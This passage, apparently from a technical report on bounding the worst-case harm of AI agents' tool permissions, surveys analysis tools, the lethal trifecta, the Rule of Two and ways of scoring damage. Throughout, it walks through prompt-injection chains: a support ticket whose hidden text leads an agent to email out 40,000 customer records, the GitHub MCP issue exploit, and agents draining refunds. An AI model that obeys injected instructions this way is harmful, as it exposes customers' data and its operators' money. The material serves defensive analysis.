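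An overclaim is also dangerous when it describes a safeguard. One tool for placing orders on a cryptocurrency exchange was described as showing a confirmation prompt before each order, but its code submitted the order directly. An analyst who trusted that description would record an approval step that didn't exist and set the maximum completed effect too low.

These numbers depend on how well software can detect mismatches between a tool's description and its code. Shi and colleagues' program, DCIChecker, collects a tool's main function, the helper functions it calls up to three levels down, and any sensitive operations. It then prompts a language model to answer whether the description and code are consistent and, separately, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it prompts the model to weigh the two explanations. The wording of the question made a large difference on 400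 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand. Asking only about consistency found 47% of the real mismatches, while asking only about inconsistency found all of them, though about a fifth of its alarms were false.

With both questions, DCIChecker found 97% of the mismatches in that sample, but it probably found a smaller share in the full dataset. Half of the sample came from tools it had flagged and half from tools it had passed, whereas in the full dataset it passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. The researchers found five missed mismatches among the 200 passed tools. At that rate, DCIChecker would have missed about 380 mismatches in the full dataset and caught roughly 83%, and the true share of mismatches among tools with descriptions would be closer to 13%. Five misses are too few for a precise estimate.

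### Deriving capabilities from code

A secret can pass from one tool to another, so checking tools one at a time isn't enough. ACaM, developed by Santra and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University and IBM, analyzes an agent's entire source code to determine what its tools can do together. It relies mainly on static analysis, which examines code without running it, and uses a language model for questions that the code's structure can't settle.

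Their example is an agent with two tools. `get_news`, described as "Return headlines for a topic," reads an access token for a news service, saves it in a dictionary called `STATE`, and uses it to fetch the headlines. `sync_prefs`, described as "Sync the user's preferences," sends everything in `STATE` to a preferences server. `STATE` also holds the user's language, so sending it looks reasonable. But once `get_news` has run, `sync_prefs` also sends the news token to the preferences server, which has no use for it.

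ACaM begins by drawing a flow graph whose nodes are components and conduits. The components here are the two tools, the control loop and the language model. Conduits are the channels that data passes through, and this agent has four: the environment variable with the token, the dictionary `STATE`, and the two network connections. Arrows show which components read or write each conduit. At this stage, the graph shows that both tools use `STATE`, but not that the token passes through it.

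Each conduit then gets a starting label from an ordered set:

PUBLIC ⊑ INTERNAL ⊑ SECRET

The environment variable is SECRET because its name indicates a credential. `STATE` starts as INTERNAL, the default for shared data inside a program. The network connections are PUBLIC because outsiders might read or write what passes over them. A language model also proposes a label for each conduit, and ACaM keeps the higher of the two labels, so the model can only make a label stricter.

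For each component, ACaM next creates a form with 19 core properties, such as whether the component reads a secret, starts other programs, runs generated code or may leak a secret. The properties cover four areas: the data the component reads and writes, how it acts on the outside world, where secrets can flow from it, and how it might affect the model. Eighteen take the value YES, NO or UNKNOWN, and one holds a secrecy label. A language model can propose extra properties for a particular agent. For this agent, it proposes one for a secret relayed through shared state.

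Static analysis then follows the data through the code, analyzing the components that write to a conduit before those that read from it. `get_news` puts the token into `STATE`, so the label of `STATE` rises from INTERNAL to SECRET. ACaM tracks secrets and untrusted text separately because untrusted text has the lowest label, PUBLIC. If a program combined that text with a secret, the result would be labeled SECRET, and that single label would not show that part of the result came from an untrusted source.

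Now ACaM fills in the forms. Static analysis fixes whatever the component's own code establishes, such as the fact that `get_news` reads a secret. The language model answers what remains and can't change the fixed values. It judges that `get_news` doesn't leak the token by sending it to the news service, since that is how the tool logs in. For `sync_prefs`, the answer depends on the other tool, so ACaM records a condition:

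may_leak_secret(sync_prefs) = NO ∨ COND(`get_news` writes a SECRET value to `STATE`)

In words, `sync_prefs` leaks nothing by itself, but it may leak a secret if `get_news` puts one in `STATE`.

Finally, ACaM passes the settled answers between components until a round changes nothing. The closure procedure stops at the same kind of point, called a fixpoint.

| Tool | Property | After filling in the form | At the fixpoint |
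|---|---|---|---|
| `get_news` | Reads a secret | YES | YES |
| `get_news` | May leak a secret | NO | NO |
| `get_news` | Takes part in a secret relay | NO, unless `sync_prefs` may leak a secret | YES |
| `sync_prefs` | Reads a secret | NO, unless `get_news` writes one to `STATE` | YES |
| `sync_prefs` | May leak a secret | NO, unless `get_news` writes one to `STATE` | YES |
| `sync_prefs` | Takes part in a secret relay | NO, unless `get_news` writes one to `STATE` | YES |

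`get_news` writes a secret to `STATE`, so all three conditions for `sync_prefs` hold, and `sync_prefs` may leak a secret. This settles the relay property for `get_news` in the same round. A search of the finished graph then finds the whole path from the environment variable through `get_news`, `STATE` and `sync_prefs` to the preferences server. Searches for other dangerous combinations use the same graph.

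If a condition is still unresolved when the rounds end, its value becomes UNKNOWN. The rules for combining answers prevent an UNKNOWN from turning into a NO by accident. For example, "NO or UNKNOWN" gives UNKNOWN, while "YES or UNKNOWN" gives YES. If ACaM can't resolve a piece of code, it is also supposed to record UNKNOWN rather than treat the code as safe. This is essential for an inventory because it shows the analyst where the list may be incomplete.

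### How far to trust the result

Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from public code repositories, including nine multi-agent systems. The agents had an average of about six tools. To measure accuracy, they took ten of the 43 and made 14 altered versions, adding hidden paths that leak a secret but leaving the tools' descriptions unchanged. They worked out the correct core properties for all 24 by hand.

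On these 24 agents, ACaM had a macro-F1 score of 98.3%. F1 combines the share of an analyser's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, and "macro" means each possible value, such as YES or UNKNOWN, counts equally. Static analysis alone scored 93.4%. Language models alone scored 81.4%, even though the researchers chose the best of 12 set-ups for each agent.

In a second test, analysers had to trace the complete path of each leak in the 14 altered agents. The researchers divided each path into seven facts, including the secret, the tool that starts the leak, the order of the calls and the way the secret gets out. An analyser's score was the fraction of these facts it got right, with half credit for partly correct ones. ACaM averaged 0.980. The best alternative, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 working directly from the code, averaged 0.903. Two conventional code scanners,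 Pysa and Semgrep, scored below 0.35 because they cannot represent a language model choosing which tool to call.

The gap between 0.980 and 0.903 understates the difference on the hardest part, which is giving the full order of calls. The language models usually named the secret and the exit correctly, but on average they failed to give that order in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM. An analyst needs the steps in between to decide which connection to cut. However, the researchers planted these leaks using patterns that ACaM looks for, so leaks that nobody designed may be harder to find.

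They therefore also ran ACaM on all 43 agents without altering them. It found 123 paths by which someone might run code or obtain credentials, and the researchers checked by hand that each one existed. It also found about 1,800 less severe paths, which they confirmed using a separate language model. Nearly 1,700 of these were ways for outside text to reach a model, which almost any agent that reads web pages will have.

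The researchers built working exploits for ten of the paths and ran them on local copies with made-up data. Six let an attacker run arbitrary code. In one of these, the agent loaded a data file at startup, and a tampered file could run code before the model made any decision. The attacker needs write access to the file, but the model can't prevent the attack by behaving well. Another exploit resembled the problem with `look_up_customer`. An agent for order enquiries had an optional identity check, and two of four attempts returned other customers' records.

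The exploits show that ACaM finds real problems, but how many it misses matters more for the bounding argument. Nobody has a complete list of the paths in the 43 unaltered agents, so the only evidence about what it misses comes from the 24 annotated agents.

ACaM could also miss real effects in a few ways. If a program builds a file name while it runs, ACaM can't tell which file it will open, so it labels the contents INTERNAL and can miss a tool that reads a secret file. Labelling all such contents SECRET would have produced too many false alarms. Early in the process, a language model reviews the proposed conduits and could discard a real one as a mistake. The model's NO answers can also be wrong. In 15 repeated runs, between 0.5% and 2% of the property values changed.

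In most other respects, ACaM errs on the side of listing extra effects. It assumes that once any tool's output reaches the model, the model could pass that output to every other tool. It also ignores code meant to clean up dangerous input, because whether the cleaning works depends on where the input goes next.

ACaM analyzes only Python and can't inspect remote services or compiled components whose source is unavailable. It also doesn't cover code that changes itself after deployment or was deliberately written to defeat analysis. A malicious tool author could therefore hide a capability by disguising the code, though Santra and colleagues intend such code to be labeled UNKNOWN. Many MCP servers run on another company's machines, so analysts again have to rely on descriptions for those.

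ACaM also doesn't replace step 3 of the inventory. Its properties record that `get_news` reads a token, but not what someone could do with that token at the news service. If the token could also be used to change the account's billing details, that would appear only in the news service's own permission settings.

### A wider but shallower map

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a different approach that works on many more programs. Its tool, AgentFlow, recognises the standard commands that five popular Python frameworks use to build agents. From these commands it draws a graph of how agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules are connected. The graph can be used to produce an agent bill of materials, which lists an agent's parts and records which ones belong together. Three existing tools that Wang and colleagues tested listed parts but recorded few or none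 of the connections that an inventory needs.

AgentFlow's main example is a research agent that can search the web but has no tool for sending email. It can hand its work to a second agent that can send email, and the two agents share a memory. An inventory of the research agent alone would omit email. AgentFlow's inventory includes the handover, the shared memory, and a rule that a person must approve each email.

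Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 programs and found 238 in which text from a prompt could influence a sensitive tool. They inspected 100 of its reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. Of the other 27, 13 involved reading local files and seven involved read-only database queries. The researchers counted these 20 as false alarms because they didn't change or delete anything. Worst-case access analysis counts reads as effects, so 93 of the 100 reports would belong in an inventory.

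In a check of 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, nine had a risk it had missed. The causes included tools that the agent's program attached while running and developers' own wrappers around system commands.

AgentFlow doesn't analyse the code inside a tool. Given the news agent, it could list `get_news` and `sync_prefs`, but it wouldn't connect them, because the dictionary they share is ordinary Python, not part of a framework. ACaM would find that connection. AgentFlow is therefore better suited to a first survey of a company's agents, including which of them can hand work to each other, and ACaM to a closer look at those with access to secrets. With either one, someone still has to read the code wherever a program wraps commands in its own functions or chooses its tools at runtime.

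## Harm from permissions used together

Under the third premise of the bounding argument, the analyst must consider permissions together as well as singly. An analyst who reviewed the shop agent's tools one at a time could easily approve three of them. `read_ticket` brings in text and changes nothing. `look_up_customer` can fetch any of the 40,000 records, but on its own it shows them only to the model. `send_email` can reach any address, but without access to records, the agent could send little worse than spam or a fraudulent message in the shop's name.

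With all three tools, the agent can give a stranger the whole customer table:

1. The stranger submits a ticket with hidden instructions to collect customer records and send them to a certain address.
2. The agent calls `read_ticket`, and the model treats the hidden text as instructions.
3. The agent calls `look_up_customer` with one customer number after another.
4. The agent calls `send_email` with the records. At 100 records a message, 400 messages cover all 40,000 customers.

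The agent's permissions allow every call in this sequence. `look_up_customer` and `send_email` are enough for the disclosure, since a model could also mistakenly send one customer the records of others. `read_ticket` lets an outsider cause it on purpose. The disclosure therefore belongs on the list for any agent with `look_up_customer` and `send_email`, even one that can't read tickets.

### Why nobody can check every combination

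An agent with n tools has 2ⁿ − n − 1 sets of two or more tools. The shop agent's five tools form 26 such sets, which an analyst could review in an afternoon, but 20 tools form 1,048,555.

The order of calls can matter too, and an agent can use the same tool repeatedly. With n tools, there are nᵏ possible sequences of k calls, so five tools allow about 9.8 million sequences of ten calls. The disclosure above takes more than 40,000 calls. These counts also exclude differences in the values passed to each tool, such as the address on an email.

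To find the worst outcome, the analyst only has to check the full set of tools, because adding a tool doesn't take away anything the agent could already do. But the analyst still has to recognise which of the possible effects are harmful, and know which tools produce them before deciding what to remove.

### The lethal trifecta

One shortcut is to look for a few properties that are dangerous together. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, who coined the term "prompt injection", gives three:

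- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, through any mechanism that could bring an attacker's text or images to the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data

Willison warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent that meets all three conditions into finding private data and sending it out. Any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click meets the third condition, the ability to send data out, because the address of the page or image can contain the stolen data.

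To apply this test to the shop agent, the analyst answers three questions about each of five tools, 15 in all, instead of checking 26 sets of tools. `look_up_customer` gives access to private data, `read_ticket` brings in untrusted content, and `send_email` communicates externally. The inventory also showed that the credential behind `read_ticket` can read any ticket, so that tool gives access to private data as well. If the shop removed `look_up_customer`, the agent could no longer read customer records, but a stranger might still get it to email out other customers' tickets.

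Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents a single connector that met all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work with a user's code repositories, some of which may be private. Anyone can file an issue (a report of a problem) in a public repository. An attacker could put instructions in an issue, and an agent that read them might copy data from a private repository into a proposed change that outsiders could see.

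This was a demonstration by researchers, not a theft from a real company, and it used no bug in the server. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private repository because it worked under the user's own account. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the problem by checking each action before they approve it, but that the researchers suspect many choose "always allow". Reading an issue, reading a file and proposing a change are all routine for a coding agent, so a review of each function alone would probably have approved them.

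The trifecta covers only data theft. A stranger who wants money from the shop agent needs only `read_ticket` and `issue_refund`, and the agent could pay without revealing anything private.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

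- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the model, such as a file, a price or a bank balance. A new session starts with a fresh context, without the text the model read before. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check.

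Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties because it processes emails from untrusted senders (A), has access to private data (B), and can send messages to other people (C). The developer could remove A by letting the assistant process only emails from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. To remove C, the developer could have a person check each draft or allow messages only to trusted recipients.

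The rule gives no credit for filters that try to catch malicious text. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study summarised by Willison (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, provides good evidence for this caution. Its 14 researchers tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original publications had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. When the researchers could keep adjusting their attacks, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

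Suppose the shop adds a catalogue agent that reads public product reviews and updates the prices and descriptions on the website. The agent sees no private data, so it doesn't meet all of the trifecta's conditions. This is correct, since it has nothing to leak. Under the Rule of Two, it clearly has A and C. If B covered only private data, the agent would have two of the three properties and could run without supervision, even though a review with hidden instructions could lead it to set every price to one cent.

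Willison raised this objection two days after Meta published the rule. Meta's diagram had labelled every combination of two properties "safe", and he pointed out that untrusted input and the ability to change state can cause harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, including one with no private data, so an agent without B may freely write to and communicate with systems, but only ones that don't matter to the user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

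On Ayzenberg's reading, the catalogue is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. That is the right answer, but to reach it the analyst must first work out how much damage a change to the catalogue could do, and the shortcut was supposed to save much of that work.

Untrusted text can also remain after the step or session that brought it in. The shop agent can copy a stranger's text from a ticket into a case note, and another agent may read the note the next day. The second agent then has property A even if it never sees a ticket. Meta also allows an agent's properties to change during a session. For example, an agent can browse the web and then lose the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. The web text is still in its context at that point, so under Meta's definition of C, the agent would also have to lose the ability to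 change those systems.

An agent can also pass the test and do great damage by mistake. Deleting the PocketOS database required only access to a production system and the ability to change it, which are properties B and C. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and recommends it as a supplement to least privilege. An agent with all three properties needs a closer look, but an analyst who finds only two hasn't necessarily found the worst outcome.

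### Linking one tool to the next

Graph methods search for the harmful chains themselves. ACaM does this by tracing data through an agent's code. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, use a graph called HarmFlow, which depends on what each tool needs and what it produces. A language model lists three things for every tool:

- its preconditions, which must hold before the tool can run
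- its effects, which are the information or changes it produces
- the harms those effects could contribute to

A file-sharing tool, for example, needs an existing document, a recipient and an account with permission to change the document's settings. It lets the recipient open the document, and the potential harm is that the wrong person sees it.

The graph has an arrow from one tool to another if an effect of the first can satisfy a precondition of the second. One precondition of the sharing tool is permission to change the document's settings. Creating a document gives that permission, so there is an arrow from the creation tool to the sharing tool. Reading a document doesn't satisfy this precondition.

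Applied to three of the shop agent's tools, the method would start from a table like this:

| Tool | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | A ticket number | A stranger's text, with any numbers or addresses in it |
| `look_up_customer` | A customer number | That customer's record |
| `send_email` | An address and something to send | A message outside the shop |

An analyst can find a harmful chain by starting at a tool that could cause the harm and working backwards. `send_email` needs something to send, which `look_up_customer` can supply. `look_up_customer` needs a customer number, which might be in a ticket. The model can also generate numbers by counting up from 1, so not every precondition has to come from another tool.

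Checking pairs takes far less work than checking sequences. Jung and colleagues used 914 tools from 30 simulated services. Those tools form about 835,000 ordered pairs, but about 638 trillion sequences of five calls. Once the arrows are in place, a program can join them into chains of any length.

Jung and colleagues then tested whether agents would follow these chains. They generated chains by walking backward at random through the graph, then turned each one into an ordinary user request that the agent could also complete safely. They tested four models on 250 such scenarios each. The share that ended in harm ranged from 7.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and averaged 19.2%. The better of two earlier methods, in which a language model proposes the sequence of tools, averaged 10.5%. Runs based on the graph also used 41.5% of the tools at least once, compared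 with 13.9% for that earlier method. This fits Jung and colleagues' suspicion that language models tend to propose familiar combinations and overlook new ones.

All four models had the same tools, so a chain that caused harm with one model belongs on the worst-case list for all four.

An arrow doesn't guarantee that the second tool will run, because its other preconditions may not hold. When an agent gets stuck at a step, X-AgentRed adds the missing precondition to the graph and looks for earlier steps that could satisfy it. Some arrows may also be missing, because a language model decides which effects match which preconditions. The random walks cover only some of the chains, and on average more than half the tools went unused. X-AgentRed can therefore find harmful combinations, but it can't establish that none remain. For the third premise, an analyst would have to draw an arrow in every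 doubtful case and follow every arrow until nothing new appeared, as in the closure procedure.

### Two harmless tools

A company can also write rules for dangerous combinations directly. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool before an agent may use it and checks every call while the agent works.

In the ToolGuardian case study, one tool reads a database and another updates projects on GitHub. The first check rejects any tool that both reads sensitive data and sends information outside. Each tool does only one of these, so both pass. The agent's task permits database reads and GitHub updates, so each call is acceptable by itself. ToolGuardian still blocks the workflow because another rule forbids an external update after a sensitive read, unless the company has made an exception for that kind of transfer.

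The published rule depends only on the order of the calls, not on whether the update contains anything from the database. It would therefore also block an agent that read a record and then marked an unrelated task as finished. An analyst can't know the order before deployment, because the agent will choose it, so the equivalent step in a worst-case analysis is to flag any agent that has both kinds of tool.

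Ravindran and Deochake tested ToolGuardian's rules on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single tool call and eight with several. One version of ToolGuardian, written as ordinary program code, judged all 20 correctly. When they removed its rules about combinations, it still judged every single-call scenario correctly but only four of the other eight, and each of its four errors let a forbidden workflow through. The perfect score means little, since the researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules. The errors are more informative because the system still had the same detailed information about every tool.

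### When the permissions belong to different agents

Suppose the shop tries to prevent the disclosure by dividing the work between two agents. A records agent reads tickets, looks up customers and saves its results in a shared folder. A mail agent can read the folder and send email. Neither agent can both look up customers and send data outside the shop. But if a ticket leads the records agent to save the whole customer table in the folder, the mail agent could send it to a stranger.

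Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for an Australian government department, that groups of agents may acquire capabilities that no member has and nobody approved. Parisel proposes controlling this with "least autonomy", which extends least privilege to the permissions of agents that can influence one another.

Parisel's method begins with a tree of the organisation. The whole company is at depth 0, its divisions are at depth 1, their departments are at depth 2, and so on down to individual resources such as files and databases. The distance between two actions depends on where their resources are in the tree:

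distance = F × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of the nearest part of the organisation that contains both resources. F is a sensitivity multiplier from 1 to 2, and the formula uses the higher of the two resources' values. F depends on whether confidentiality, integrity (protection against wrongful changes) or both are at stake, and on whether the resource's label concerns approving access or having it. If both actions use the same resource, the distance is zero.

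| Nearest common part | D | F | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 × 1/2 = 1.0 |
| One division | 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 × 1/8 ≈ 0.17 |
| One division | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 × 1/8 = 0.125 |
| One department | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 × 1/32 ≈ 0.06 |

Each further level of depth divides the distance by four, while the multiplier can at most double it, so sensitivity can never outweigh position in the tree. In the last two rows, a pair of highly sensitive resources in one department scores lower than a pair of unimportant ones in different departments. Parisel says that the distance measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation, not how severe an operation would be.

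The next step is an influence graph, with an arc from one agent to another if two conditions hold:

1. The agents "meet". Either the first can write to something that the second can read, or the two can communicate directly. Parisel counts direct communication in both directions, because even a reply to a request can contain instructions.
2. The influence potential is at or above a threshold that the organisation chooses. For agents that meet through a shared resource, the potential is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For agents that communicate directly, it is the largest distance between any action of one and any action of the other.

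An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arcs. A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a chosen distance, the organisation has explicitly allowed every arc, and no two agents form a forbidden combination.

In Parisel's worked example, one agent requests the release of something and another decides whether to grant it. The requesting agent writes evidence to a queue that the deciding agent reads, so the two agents meet. The requesting agent can also write a market-risk report in Finance, and the deciding agent can read a deployment policy in Engineering. The report and the policy are 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.219 apart, which is exactly the threshold, so the graph includes the arc. This combination of permissions is forbidden because the requesting agent can influence the decision about its own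 request.

The deciding agent also writes its decisions to a queue that the requesting agent reads. Parisel calls this meeting "genuine", but everything involved is in one department, so the potential is only about 0.014 and the graph has no arc in that direction.

The shop's two agents show a larger gap. They are connected only through the shared folder, so the formula compares only what the records agent can write with what the mail agent can read. Both are the folder, so the potential is zero and any threshold above zero removes the arc. The formula leaves out the customer records because the records agent reads them, and the emails because the mail agent writes them. If the agents could also message each other directly, the formula would compare all their actions, and the arc might appear.

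Much of the result also depends on the organisation's choices, including the multipliers, the threshold and the shape of the tree. Moving a team to another division could add or remove arcs without changing what any agent can do. An arc does not show that harm is feasible, either. Parisel describes the influence potential as a measure of risk in how a system is configured, and it is not evidence that data flows between two agents or that one can command the other. For instance, the second agent's software might accept only a date from the shared resource.

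The scores may still help an analyst decide which links to examine first, as long as every link stays on the list. The closure procedure described earlier can find the shop's problem without scores. If the analyst treats the two agents as one system, a ticket leads to the customer records, the records lead to the folder, and the folder leads to an email. The shop can do this because it runs both agents and can list what each one reaches. When the agents belong to different organisations, Reid and colleagues warn, their interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

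## Measuring how bad the worst outcome is

The third premise of the bounding argument requires the analyst to find the shop agent's harmful chains and to judge which result is worst and how bad it would be. Emailing out 40,000 customer records mainly hurts the customers, while paying refunds to strangers hurts only the shop. To compare these outcomes, the analyst needs to know what makes one worse than another.

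### What to compare

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, vary the risk of an agent's action in six ways: how harmful its direct output is, how many people or things it touches, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on the affected component, whether anyone can intercept the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can restore what it changed. OpenAI also asks which outcomes would be costly, regulated or difficult to detect afterwards. For the shop agent, the comparison might look like this:

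| | Customer records emailed out | Refunds paid to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| People or records | Up to 40,000 customers | The shop |
| Money | Fines and claims, hard to estimate | Up to $200 a call |
| Reversibility | None once a stranger has a copy | The bank may recover some payments |
| Spread | Criminals can use the data against customers elsewhere | Other bills go unpaid if the account runs dry |
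| Time to detection | Perhaps when a customer complains | When someone checks the account |
| Cost of recovery | Contacting every customer | Tracing and disputing each payment |

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) explains that reversibility matters because an irreversible harm cannot be repaired or compensated for. But reversibility depends on the system as well as the action. Adding text to a file is reversible on a drive that keeps earlier versions, for example, but Owiredu-Ashley (2026) classed it as irreversible in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* because the test environment's drive kept none.

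Backups make a deletion reversible only if the agent can't destroy them too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete, rewrite or replace backups, or shorten how long the system keeps them. It warns that an agent that can't delete a backup directly may still be able to do so indirectly. The analyst should therefore check whether the closure includes the backups before entering "reversible" in the table.

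A harm that looks small for one agent can grow when it spreads to others. *CARI* (2026) tested an attack by a malicious developer who controlled a service that ten other developers' coding agents used. Over 15 runs for each of three models, the attacker compromised an average of between 84.7% and 98.7% of those agents. *CARI* calls this share the blast radius, but the share doesn't measure how much damage each compromised agent could do.

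The evidence suggests that agents don't reliably become more careful as the stakes rise. Shang and colleagues tested 20 models on scenarios in which they changed one kind of risk at a time. When they removed the check before an action took effect, 52.3% of the cases that models had previously handled safely became unsafe. One likely reason is that the same action can be safe when somebody will review it and unsafe when nobody will. Analysts shouldn't lower a severity estimate on the assumption that the model will notice this difference.

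### Why reading can be irreversible

A read-only tool can do harm even though reading a customer's record leaves the database unchanged. Owiredu-Ashley's severity scale puts all 14 read-only tools in the test environment at the lowest level. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses the verbs in an add-on's description and the type of web request it makes to judge whether its effects can be undone. A method like that could easily fail to flag "fetch" and "look up".

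However, a read makes a copy even if it changes nothing. When `look_up_customer` returns a record, the record enters the model's context, and the model can then put it in an email or a case note. If another company runs the model, the harness may also send the record to that company, where it might remain in a log. Once a stranger has a copy, the shop can reset the customer's password but can't change their date of birth. This is why OpenAI warns that a disclosure cannot always be undone.

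How bad a disclosure is depends on who receives the data. A model provider with a contract to protect the data is a much smaller concern than a stranger who asked for it in a ticket. For each read, the analyst should therefore record everyone who could receive the result.

Reading can also put a system out of service. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) tested agents that query databases. One of them, LAMBDA, started a query that paired every row of one 13.8-million-row table with every row of another, or about 190 trillion pairs. LAMBDA had no way to cancel a query, so it stopped responding for 30 minutes. Unlike a disclosure, an outage doesn't leave data with a stranger, but an analyst who looked only for write permissions would miss both.

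### Working out the refund loss

The refund loss is easier to calculate. At the enforced limits of $200 a call and 60 calls a minute, the agent can lose $12,000 a minute, or $720,000 in an unnoticed hour. In general:

loss ≤ amount per call × calls per minute × minutes until somebody stops the agent

The last factor depends on when staff notice the loss and how quickly they can stop the agent, so it isn't in the payment system's settings. If the refunds began at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody noticed until 9 a.m. on Monday, the formula would give $45.4 million. The shop's account would be empty long before then, so the loss would stop at the shop's balance plus any overdraft its bank allowed.

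The $200 limit therefore caps the cost of one call but not of a whole run. Similarly, a limit on how many records fit in one email doesn't cap the total sent, since the agent can send another email. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns about actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. Its nested controls start with a sandbox and end with limits on the rate of calls and on total spending.

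Suppose the shop adds an enforced daily limit of $2,000. At full speed the agent could use this up in ten seconds, but then it would have to stop until the next day. If nobody noticed for an hour, the shop would now lose $2,000, or $4,000 if the hour ran past midnight. If nobody noticed for a whole 30-day month, it would still lose $60,000, so someone has to check the account eventually, but no longer within minutes. The limit also means that an attacker who uses up the day's allowance prevents the agent from paying genuine refunds until the following day.

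*Bounded Agents* specifies that the payment system should charge each action to the budget before carrying it out, in a single step that other actions can't interrupt. Otherwise, requests that arrive together may all pass the same check. If the agent has spent $1,800 and makes five $200 requests at once, each may appear to fit within the limit, and the day's total could reach $2,800. All copies of the agent also have to share one limit, because ten copies with separate limits could lose $20,000 a day.

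The daily limit covers only refunds that the agent pays through `issue_refund`, so the finance clerk might still pay $5,000 after reading a false note.

### Scoring the damage in tests

Unlike a refund, a deleted repository or a leaked document has no set monetary value, so researchers have tried to score such damage instead. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* introduces DamageFlow, a benchmark that scores the damage agents do in simulated attacks. Its environments include email, documents, code repositories and a registry of MCP tools. DamageFlow compares the state of an environment before and after the agent acts, then scores the changes that took effect, regardless of the agent's own explanation.

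Its Blast Radius Score has four parts:

- the sensitivity of the resource
- the impact of the action
- how far the effect spreads
- the cost of recovery

In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against each of two agents, but the agents' Blast Radius Scores differed by a factor of 89. The pilot is good evidence that comparing only success rates can miss large differences in damage.

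The factor of 89 itself is much less informative, because it depends on how the benchmark's designers scored different kinds of damage. Suppose one agent writes two incorrect drafts, and another writes one incorrect draft and deletes a repository. If the deletion scores ten times as much as a draft, the second agent's total is 5.5 times the first's. If it scores a thousand times as much, the ratio is about 500. The second agent has the higher total either way, but if the first had leaked a document instead of writing a second draft, the scoring could also determine which agent's total was higher.

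The pilot also measures what agents did, which may be much less than their access allows. For worst-case analysis, DamageFlow is more useful as a source of possible outcomes, especially because it can score the damage a blocked call would have caused.

Owiredu-Ashley avoids numerical weights by putting each run on a seven-level scale, according to the worst action that advanced the attacker's goal:

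| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harmful effect |
| 1 | A control blocked the attempt |
| 2 | A reversible action affected only the user |
| 3 | An irreversible action affected only the user |
| 4 | The effect reached another person, an outside address or shared data |
| 5 | Someone gained further access |
| 6 | Two or more harmful actions escalated in severity |

With the dangerous tools removed from GPT-4o mini, the recorded attack success rate fell from 40% to zero, but scoring the runs on the scale revealed a leak in one of 55. The agent had invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the attacker's message in the invitation. The benchmark missed this because it checked only for an email. In another comparison, a defence that marks untrusted text reduced the success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at level 5 or 6 rose from one to three out of 50.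 That increase is too small to show that the defence makes the worst attacks more likely, but it shows why an average success rate can't be used to measure the worst case.

The order of the levels still implies that some kinds of harm are worse than others. Inviting an outsider to a calendar event is level 4, even if the user can withdraw the invitation, while permanently deleting a user's own file is only level 3. The scale also doesn't account for quantity, so emailing one customer record to a stranger gets the same level as emailing all 40,000.

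*Data Agents Under Attack* rates attack outcomes on five levels of severity, from blocked attacks to effects on the computer that hosts the agent. Most attacks on DataInterpreter ended at the lowest level, but of the four systems tested, it also had the largest share of attacks that reached the highest level. Attacks at that level could create scheduled tasks that kept carrying out the attacker's actions.

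An analyst can also calculate a score from permissions alone, without running tests. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (2025) defines the blast radius of an account on Microsoft's cloud as the largest organisational distance between any two places where it has permissions. Like the distance in Parisel's method, this score depends mainly on where resources are in the organisation, so the analyst still has to work out what the account could destroy.

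### One scale or a list of intolerable outcomes

Safety engineers have sorted different kinds of harm into shared categories for decades. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard also known as MIL-STD-882E, has four:

| Category | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
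| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

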